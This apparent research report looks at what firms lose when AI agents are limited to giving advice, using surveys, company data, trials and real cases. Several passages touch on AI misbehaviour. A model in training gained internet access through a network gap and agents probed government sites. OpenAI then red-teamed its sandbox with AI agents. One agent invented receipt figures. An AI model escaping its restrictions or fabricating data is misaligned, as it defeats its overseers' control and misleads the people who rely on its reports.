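
The imaginary firm's payment credentials were worth 40,000 dollars a year while its AI acted. If a real firm's agents rarely pay for anything, its credentials are worth close to nothing now, so the firm would lose little on them by switching to an advice-only AI.

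Tools are different because people use them heavily, especially in software development. If a team of programmers took away its AI's ability to edit files and run commands, they would notice the same afternoon. But they could still edit the code and run the tests and commands themselves. They would mainly lose time applying changes that the AI could only suggest, so the loss would affect the way they had reorganised their work more than the tools themselves.

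The case for dependence on acting tools is weaker outside software. Half of the published tools only read data, and few people have downloaded the ones meant for business and finance. In the earlier calculation, a newcomer gives up 75,000 dollars a year by choosing an advice-only AI, and an established firm gives up 230,000. A purchasing department in 2026 is more likely to resemble the newcomer. Dependence therefore differs less between tools and payments than between programmers and everyone else.

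Advice can also earn money without much of the new payment machinery. The assistants that sent shoppers to retailers in November needed product pages and prices that software could read, and the retailers needed only the checkouts they already had. A retailer that cleaned up its catalogue for AI can use that work with both advice-only AI and agents, while one that paid to accept signed mandates from agents is still waiting for customers to use them.

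Downloads of the MCP servers in Stein's sample rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. A judgment based on the first number, that firms didn't depend on agents' tools, would have been right for about a year. Agent payments could grow the same way now that card issuers are ready and Shopify has joined. They could also stall, because a wrong purchase is harder to undo than a bad line of code and shops can turn agents away. If they do grow, a firm that delays its decision about unattended payment will be deciding after its credentials have become valuable.

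## Surveys, company records and experiments on reorganised work

The imaginary firm lost 230,000 dollars a year by giving up its agent, and 150,000 of that came from its reorganised workflows, but the 150,000 was a guess. Download counts can't improve that guess. Surveys, company records and experiments are more useful, although the best of them cover software development, and purchasing may work differently.

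### Five steps in a customer chat

A workflow that delegates action to AI usually has five steps: intake, decision, execution, checking and exceptions. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes how the Chinese shopping platform Taobao used all five when it let AI answer some of its customers. A language model sorted incoming chats into those the AI could handle and those it couldn't. The AI answered the first group while staff and an algorithm monitored the chats. When the algorithm flagged a chat as at risk of going badly, a person took over and finished it. Staff could also step in on their own.

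The table shows what would probably happen to each step if the AI could only recommend a reply.

| Step | Taobao's process | If the AI only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Language model sorts the chats | Survives, because ordinary code can route each chat using the model's estimate |
| Decision | AI works out a reply | Survives as a draft |
| Execution | AI sends the reply | Fails unless a person or a program sends it |
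| Checking | Staff and an algorithm watch live chats | Slows down, because staff read every draft before it goes out |
| Exceptions | A person takes over partway through | Survives, and may get easier because the person already knows the chat |

A fixed program could take over the execution step in some customer chats, for example by sending a standard reply about a delivery date. It would do badly with a customer who wanted to argue about a refund. Ordering a machine part is easier to automate because an order has only a few fields and the firm can write rules for each. How much a redesigned workflow loses with an advice-only AI therefore depends partly on whether the firm can write rules for the execution step.

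How easily a company can go back to having people handle the work also depends on who is left to do it. Fewer than 10 percent of Taobao's chats were eligible for the AI, and people still handled the rest from start to finish. In a 17-day experiment, 345 of 647 workers used a process in which people handled every chat, so the company could evidently still run one. A firm that had sent 90 percent of its chats to AI and dismissed most of its staff would find it much harder to go back.

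### Who has redesigned and who has cut jobs

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, reports an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, held in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above 1 billion dollars, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. No more than about 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single business function.

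The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on earnings before interest and taxes, however, stayed about the same as in 2025, at 37 percent.

McKinsey also asked whether organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI. It defines "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5 percent of earnings to AI and call its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them said yes, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey, which advises companies on such redesigns, presents the redesigns as part of the reason for the high performers' success.

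By the same numbers, roughly five in six of the respondents who reported a redesign were not high performers. There were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 68 high performers and 357 others had redesigned their workflows. (These figures are approximate because McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of the world economy.) A redesign may help, but most firms that have done one can't yet point to large profits that they would lose by reversing it.

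The question also doesn't distinguish AI that acts from AI that advises. Chatbots were the most widely scaled tool, at 47 percent of respondents, and a firm can redesign a workflow around a chatbot that only gives advice. High performers were 2.7 times as likely as others to be scaling agentic AI, but they were also more likely to be scaling chatbots, so the survey can't show which tool the redesigned workflows depend on.

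The figures on jobs are more useful for judging whether a firm could go back. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Most firms therefore probably still employ people who know how to do the work by hand. But a company of 20,000 could report no change and still have moved all five of its buyers to other jobs. Cuts may also still come, as 39 percent of respondents now expect them in the coming year, though last year's forecast was about twice as high as the result and this one may be too.

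### The company that doubled its pull requests

Company records are better evidence than a manager's impression, though few researchers get to see them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the records of an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it joins the main code.

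The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started, and the rest built up with use. Developers weren't assigned to AI at random, so the researchers are surer of the direction of the effect than of its size.

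Human review didn't keep up with output. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and another half were approved without comment. Users of Claude Code similarly accept nearly every permission prompt.

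People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests by the end, but the number they reviewed more than doubled. For every 100 pull requests in the baseline period, there were about 310 by the end. People reviewed roughly 89 of the first 100 and 211 of the 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. To get back to 89 percent coverage at the new volume, people would have to review about 276, or 31 percent more than they did.

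The company rebuilt the checking step to avoid this. AI reviewers commented on most of the code, and towards the end of the period the company began routing some pull requests through automatic approval. If AI could only advise, the company could keep the AI reviewers, since commenting is a form of advice, but it would have to drop automatic approval or base it on fixed rules, such as approving only small changes that pass every test. Writing code would change more, because by the end of the period the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI. With an advice-only AI, developers would have to apply and test the changes themselves.

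Developers elsewhere also use AI mostly as an adviser when they review code. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that a person then handled, and between 13 and 23 percent let it comment on its own. The paper's interviews suggest that a growing backlog of pull requests leads people to adopt AI review, which would fit what happened at the company.

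AI-written code doesn't have to get less review, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mainly AI developers. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people with loose habits may account for much of it. But reviewers also left fewer comments per line on code that showed no sign of AI use, which suggests they were stretched generally.

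Weaker review had no obvious effect on quality at the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and soon after submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. point out that these measures would miss many defects and problems that appear only during maintenance.

They also consider the company close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, AI raised output by about 12 percent, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44 percent in newer ones. A firm whose work depends on old systems may lose less by giving up agents.

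The tools were also expensive. Spending on Claude Code rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. An AI that only answers questions would probably use less computing than an agent that works for hours, so a firm comparing the two should subtract the agent's extra computing cost from its value.

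### More code but few more releases

Pull requests are an intermediate product, and customers benefit only from released software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used AI. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

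Researchers studied three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside. Autonomous agents take a task and work on it unsupervised. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Software releases rose much less, by 10 percent with autocomplete alone and 30 percent with all three.

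Autocomplete is the closest of the three to advice, because the developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. By these figures, a developer who went back from all three tools to autocomplete alone would make half as many commits (140 instead of 280 for every 100 before AI) but only about 15 percent fewer releases (110 instead of 130). The loss from going back to an advice-only AI might be smaller, since one built on a current model could do far more than finish a line of code.

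Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. Their model has several stages, but a single stage shows the idea. Let A be the amount of code that AI supplies and H the human effort spent on it, and suppose both matter equally and start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

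output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

| AI's code (A) | Human effort (H) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.89 |

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent. Once there is plenty of code, 50 percent more human effort raises output by another 50 percent. If a firm with plenty of code cut what its AI produces from ten times the starting amount to two times, it would lose about 4 percent of its output.

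This is encouraging for advice-only AI. If people limit how much work gets done, a firm that gives up agents loses less than the agents' activity suggests. And if an adviser can help people review code faster, it could be worth more than an agent that writes more code for them to review.

But a firm can also respond by removing the human limit, as the company with automatic approval began to do. As it delegates more of the checking, the elasticity of 0.25 describes its work less well, and it would lose more by going back to human checks. The estimate also comes from public code and leaves out most of the software that companies write for internal use. Releases are also a rough measure of value. Across four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months.

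### Trials of AI that acts and AI that advises

The cleanest evidence would come from trials that randomly assign people doing the same job to an AI that acts or an AI that advises, but such trials are rare. The standard summary of earlier work is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis covered more than 100 experiments on combinations of people and AI, and that only a small subset delegated decisions in a structured way.

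Most newer trials compare AI with no AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), for example, an AI that its seller calls an agent gave suggestions to administrators who manage employees' access to company systems. Their accuracy rose by 48 percent and they worked 43 percent faster. Advice alone can evidently be valuable, but this kind of trial can't show how much more the AI would have achieved by changing the settings itself.

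*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) directly compared two coding tools, using 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used a coding agent. Each student had 40 minutes with Copilot, which suggested code, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that could also create files and run programs. The order was random, and each student had the same type of task both times. Students solved 25 percent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent.

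Students who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. The agent's average rises to 27.9 minutes when the time it spent working alone is included, so it saved the students effort but did not finish sooner. The difference in effort came largely from installing the right software, running the code and pasting in error messages, which students had to do themselves with Copilot. The agent did most of this without being asked. One student using Copilot spent about eight minutes on the installation alone.

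This supports the view that taking away an AI's power to act makes it less useful, but the study was small and three of its four authors worked for the company that makes OpenHands. The students could also choose which model to use with Copilot, whereas the agent always used the same one, so the comparison wasn't purely between advice and action. A fixed program can also install software, so a Copilot user with a good installation script might have recovered some of the lost time. Fifty-five percent of the students felt they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's.

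The other comparison used the same model throughout. Zhu and colleagues put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which each player valued differently. Everybody played three games in random order. In one, an Advisor proposed each move, and the player could accept, change or ignore it. In another, a Coach commented on moves the player had planned. In the third, players could hand a turn to a Delegate, which moved without their approval.

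The researchers scored each group by its share of the largest possible gain. Groups without AI had scored 0.537 in an earlier study. Access to the Delegate added 0.084, the Coach 0.026 and the Advisor 0.006. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10).

Even this modest advantage is uncertain. The groups without AI weren't randomised together with the groups that had it. Players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten seconds to reply, which hurt players who then had to read its advice but not those who had delegated. The Delegate groups also scored about 0.62, higher than the AI's 0.595 in simulations where it played all three seats, so the estimate may be too high.

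Accepted offers that came from the Advisor created an average of 3.20 units of joint gain, close to the 3.29 for the Delegate's offers. Offers that players in the Advisor games made without help were worth only 2.68. The advice was therefore about as good as the delegated moves, and the groups lost gains only when players ignored or changed it.

Neither study included a fixed program that acts on the AI's advice. In the chip game, a program that submitted every suggestion within some simple limits would probably have done about as well as the Delegate, because nobody would have reconsidered the suggestions. This favours a fixed program where the AI's advice is reliable and mistakes do little harm. In the game, the worst result was a smaller bonus, but a buyer who overrules a recommended bearing may have noticed that the bore is wrong.

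Employees might also resist delegation. When asked which they would use again, 44 percent of the players chose the Advisor and 19 percent chose the Delegate. If a firm switched from agents to advice, its staff might accept the change more readily than its accountants would.

A third study, by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues, compared 48 workers with four kinds of agent on 16 tasks, according to PPC Land's *AI agents complete human work 88% faster but with significant quality gaps*. eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* reports that in one experiment, agents did the repetitive, easily programmed steps and people did those that needed judgement or checking, which kept quality at the human level and raised efficiency by 69 percent. In another case, an agent that couldn't read the figures in images of receipts made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. An advice-only AI could invent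 a price in the same way, so a firm that switched to one would still need a person or program to compare its figures with the originals.

### Which parts of a redesign work with any AI

Some parts of a redesign help regardless of what the AI is allowed to do, while others depend on it working unattended. The table applies this distinction to the purchasing department.

| Part of the redesign | AI advises, a person acts | AI advises, a fixed program acts |
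|---|---|---|
| Cleaned product and supplier data | Useful | Useful |
| Written purchasing procedures | Useful to staff and to the AI | Become the program's rules |
| Tests, such as matching invoices to orders | Useful | Needed |
| Logs | Useful, but simpler | Needed |
| Fewer buyers | Too few to place the orders | Enough if exceptions are rare |
| Orders at any hour | Wait until morning | Continue, except for exceptions |
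| More orders | Must fall, or staff must grow | Mostly continue |

The high performers in McKinsey's survey are more likely than others to have organised their data for AI to use, to measure what AI achieves, and to have decided when a person must check its output. A firm that gave up agents could keep all three practices, because none requires an AI that acts. The survey can't show how much of the profit comes from these practices.

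Cost depends mainly on staffing and order volume. Suppose the department places 1,000 orders a month and an employee needs ten minutes for each. Placing them all by hand would take 167 hours, roughly a full-time job. If a fixed program placed 800, the employee would need only 33 hours for the rest. Now suppose the agent had made ordering so cheap that the firm bought in smaller lots and placed 3,000 orders a month. Placing them all by hand would take 500 hours, or 100 if the program placed the same share. The firm could return to larger lots, but it would need room to store the parts.

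Working hours are harder to judge, because some of what looks like unattended execution may be people working late to supervise it. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a similar pattern in a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The developers merged 27.2 percent more pull requests and made 19.6 percent more commits outside their usual schedules. A firm that gave up agents would not have to replace any hours spent supervising them.

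A software firm that went back to an AI that only advised would still have to maintain the code it had added while using agents, whereas a buyer who goes back to ordering bearings by hand has nothing to maintain from the agent's old orders. Between 2024 and 2026, the company in He and colleagues' study went from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines of code, and by the end people were commenting on only a fifth of the changes. Its developers would have to maintain all that code, including parts that nobody had read closely.

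## Cases in which AI lost permission to act

None of those trials took an agent away from people who had already built their work around it. Since late 2025, AI has lost permission to act in several real cases, all smaller in scale than a whole firm switching to advice-only AI. OpenAI suspended tool use by its best models and scaled back a feature for buying goods inside ChatGPT. Amazon went to court to keep another company's shopping agent off its site, and more than 150 Chinese apps refused to let a phone assistant operate them. The infrastructure built for the AI could then sit idle, support the same AI in an advisory role, or be used by another agent.

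### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In September 2026 a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access because of a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, then suspended "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model after its training. Read literally, the pause still let OpenAI's staff question these models as long as the models used no tools, so during the pause they would have been able only to give advice.

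OpenAI's pause in training was short. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's statement, in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, gives the length as 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. But OpenAI announced the wider pause only on 25 September, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, carried by Boston 25 News, so most of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

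Customers probably noticed little. OpenAI wrote that it had resumed "internal inference", which suggests that it had restricted its own use of the models but not its customers'. None of these reports mentions an interruption to ChatGPT. OpenAI held its developer conference on 29 September, during the pause, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Work on customer-facing products had also continued during a two-week pause over the summer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

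Some agents kept working during the pause. OpenAI required further security testing before the pause could end, and it used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI was therefore using the isolation, network limits and monitoring it had built for agents while its best models were officially on hold.

OpenAI returned to agents, with tighter limits and no internet access in training. It gave up only the model involved in the incident, which it said it would not train further. In the statements these outlets quote, OpenAI doesn't mention keeping the models as advisers. Its response fits the worry that better guardrails entrench agents.

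A purchasing firm would learn very little about switching from a pause this short. Suppose its agent places 1,000 orders a month and stops for 11 days. About 370 orders would come due. If a fifth of them were urgent, an employee could place those by hand in about 12 hours and leave the rest until the agent came back. No firm would hire a buyer or write a fixed program for that. But OpenAI said it expects to "hit pause" again. If such pauses ever reached its customers, a firm would have a reason to keep an employee who can place orders by hand.

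### The checkout inside ChatGPT

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, starting with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, according to a timeline by Vorniceanu (2026). In the process described in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, a shopper told ChatGPT what they wanted and received recommendations. If the merchant had enabled the feature, the shopper could confirm delivery details and pay without leaving the app. The merchant shipped the goods and handled returns.

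The AI was hardly acting on its own, because the shopper approved every purchase. Vorniceanu cites the research firm Forrester, which argued in late 2025 that agentic payments did not yet exist, since most so-called agents only helped people search and compare. OpenAI therefore had little delegated authority to withdraw. It removed the option to complete a purchase in the same place the AI gave its advice.

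Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November 2025, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). Sales were disappointing. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who end up buying, was a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for those that required clicking through to Walmart's site. He attributed the gap to customers' fear of receiving five boxes from five separate checkouts when they wanted one.

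The comparison isn't controlled. The products may have differed, and shoppers who click through are probably keener to buy. Walmart also prefers to have customers on its own site. But Etsy, which had less reason to complain, made few sales too, and The Information reported that OpenAI staff had noticed people researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that merchants would use their own checkouts and that ChatGPT would concentrate on helping people find products. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026), OpenAI also expanded the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it had introduced with its in-app checkout, so that merchants could feed their catalogues and promotions into ChatGPT. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Best Buy and The Home Depot had already joined. ChatGPT used the feeds for side-by-side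 comparisons and other recommendations, which an advice-only AI could also offer.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an asset used for action being reused for advice. It supports the high value the imaginary firm still gave its read interfaces, although neither OpenAI nor the merchants have put a price on the feeds. Etsy told Modern Retail that ChatGPT's recommendations were bringing visitors to its sellers and that losing the checkout wouldn't change its strategy much.

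Some of the payment handling moved to merchants. Walmart put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Customers link their Walmart accounts and their carts stay in sync. They can again buy without leaving the conversation, but Walmart's system now takes the payment. PYMNTS's *Walmart Shuts Down Agentic Commerce With OpenAI* reported that this approach was already performing better. Etsy was working on its own app for ChatGPT.

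OpenAI's checkout had not returned by 11 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described new tools that let verified firms manage their profiles in ChatGPT and offer automated agents that answer customers' questions. Mastercard's recent agreement with OpenAI might bring purchasing back in some form. Meanwhile, merchants are getting agents for their own websites through products such as the one covered in PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026).

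Merchants lost little when the checkout failed, mainly the work they had put into connecting their order systems to ChatGPT. But the checkout had sold little, so its end is almost no evidence about payment systems that customers do use.

### Amazon and Perplexity's browser

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a user's shopping accounts and place orders. Amazon demanded on 31 October 2025 that Perplexity keep the agent off Amazon's store, and sued in November. It accused Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon also claims that the companies had agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and that Perplexity broke the agreement, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

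A federal judge barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026. An appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

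Comet may never have stopped shopping on Amazon. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) described the August ruling as allowing the agent to "continue", which suggests that the ban had little or no practical effect while Perplexity appealed. If so, the dispute is no evidence of what happens to assets once an agent has gone. Amazon had built nothing for Comet, which used pages meant for people. Under a lasting ban, Perplexity would still have had its browser for other shops and a payment partnership with PayPal.

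Amazon relied mainly on a federal computer-hacking statute, which required it to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information from them. Amazon didn't have to show that Perplexity placed any orders, so an advice-only AI that logged in to a customer's account just to check prices could face the same accusation. Limiting its agent to advice wouldn't have protected Perplexity from the claim unless users had fetched the pages themselves.

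The appeals court sided with Perplexity because it considered the users, who direct Comet, to be the ones accessing Amazon. That reasoning would probably also protect an adviser or a fixed program that worked at a user's direction. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The court was ruling on a temporary ban, and Amazon can still win at trial.

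Amazon refused Perplexity's agent while running one of its own. Since April 2025, its "Buy for Me" feature has let some US customers order goods from other retailers, with an AI agent working through the other shop's checkout. Amazon says it sued for security reasons, while Perplexity says Amazon sued because agents don't look at the advertisements on its pages.

### ByteDance's phone assistant

The refusals in China have lasted longer. In December 2025 ZTE released a phone with an assistant built on Doubao, the AI model of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The assistant could read the screen, switch between apps and tap buttons for the owner. Kenh14's *Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, a Vietnamese article, reports that the messaging app WeChat broke off sessions and warned of an abnormal login environment, banking apps refused transactions until the owner turned the assistant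 off, and Taobao, Alipay and other large services blocked logins.

Kenh14 attributes much of this to automatic checks for unusual swiping and scrolling, so the apps could react without their managers deciding to. ByteDance had already designed the assistant to pause before passwords and payments, but that didn't satisfy the companies behind the apps.

ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026. It answers questions about what is on the screen and searches the owner's photos, messages and notes, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). Its ability to operate other apps, which had caused the trouble, is now only in beta. The reading features, which suit an advice-only AI, are now the more dependable part of the product.

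The refusals may not be the reason. ByteDance said it was emphasising stability, and any cautious company might test phone control for longer than search. The assistant also still does more than advise. Global Times' *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* gives the example of an owner who asks for a car to the office. The assistant confirms the address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order. ZTE's Nubia brand also went ahead with a new handset that includes the assistant, so the hardware still had some value to the brand.

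ByteDance then asked app developers for comments on a protocol for automated screen control. When the 30-day comment period ended in October, 151 apps had refused (Yicai Global, 2026, *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*). A week later the number was 155 (최, 2026, *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동*). Four companies accounted for almost three-quarters of the 155, with 66 apps from Tencent, which owns WeChat, 23 from Alibaba, 14 from Kuaishou and 11 from Meituan. ByteDance promises that the assistant won't operate apps that refuse, and developers can refuse at any time.

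Tencent and Alibaba have their own assistants that compete with Doubao. Tencent's draws on WeChat, and Alibaba's connects AI with shopping. The rival AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. As with Amazon, some of the resistance is probably about whose agent gets to act. An agent that the app's owner trusts could still use whatever the owner has built.

By 21 October ByteDance had begun restricting the assistant in banking, payment and lending apps on its own initiative. 최 describes concerns including one-time codes exposed on the screen, mistaken trades that are hard to reverse, and uncertainty about whether the bank, the user, the AI company or the phone maker would pay for an accident. Those concerns apply to any company's agent. An advice-only AI that explained a bank statement would avoid the mistaken trades and much of the argument about liability, but it would still have to see private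 data on the screen.

### How far the cases go as tests

The real cases fall well short of a good test, which would take agents away from a whole industry for a year or more, give its firms a capable advice-only AI, and compare their costs and output before and after.

| Case | How long the AI went without permission | Who or what acted instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's most capable models | 6 to 11 days | Agents ran the security tests, and other work probably waited |
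| OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT | Since March 2026 | Shoppers at merchants' checkouts, or the merchants' own apps |
| Comet on Amazon | Unclear, and less than five months | Shoppers, if the agent stopped at all |
| Doubao in other companies' apps | Since December 2025 in some apps | Phone owners, or possibly the apps' own assistants |

The short duration distorts the result in both directions. Work that can wait a week isn't lost, so a brief pause makes agents look easier to give up than they are. But a week is also too short for a firm to adapt its systems, so the result doesn't show how much of the systems' value a longer switch would preserve.

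If users could switch to another supplier's agent, the case tests how much they depended on the original supplier. Walmart could move its customers from OpenAI's checkout to Sparky because ChatGPT still accepted apps that take orders. A rule against all AI that acts might have prevented that move too, depending on how much Sparky decides for itself. Merchants would still have had their ordinary websites, which were selling more anyway.

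The cases in which companies chose to give up a permission are also a biased sample, because few firms would volunteer to switch off an agent that was earning them a lot of money. The checkout that OpenAI dropped had few users. Refusals by outsiders avoid this bias, because Amazon and Tencent had no reason to spare Perplexity's or ByteDance's most valuable features. But those agents were new, so few users can have come to rely on them before the refusals began.

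No company in these cases replaced an agent with a system like Scientist AI or connected an AI's advice to a fixed program. ChatGPT's shopping recommendations came closest to a strong adviser, but they replaced a payment screen that shoppers had operated themselves, rather than an agent. The cases didn't test the arrangement that should preserve the most value in identity, permission and payment systems, so they can't count against it.

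These cases also leave out reorganised workflows, which accounted for most of the imaginary firm's loss. That firm had moved its purchasing staff to other jobs, whereas a merchant that drops a checkout or a phone owner who has to tap the buttons again has made no such change. OpenAI's pause might be more like the firm's situation, if its researchers normally rely on the models they had to stop using. The company's internal logs for late September could show how much of the models' usual work people did by hand, how much they gave to weaker models and how much they left until October.
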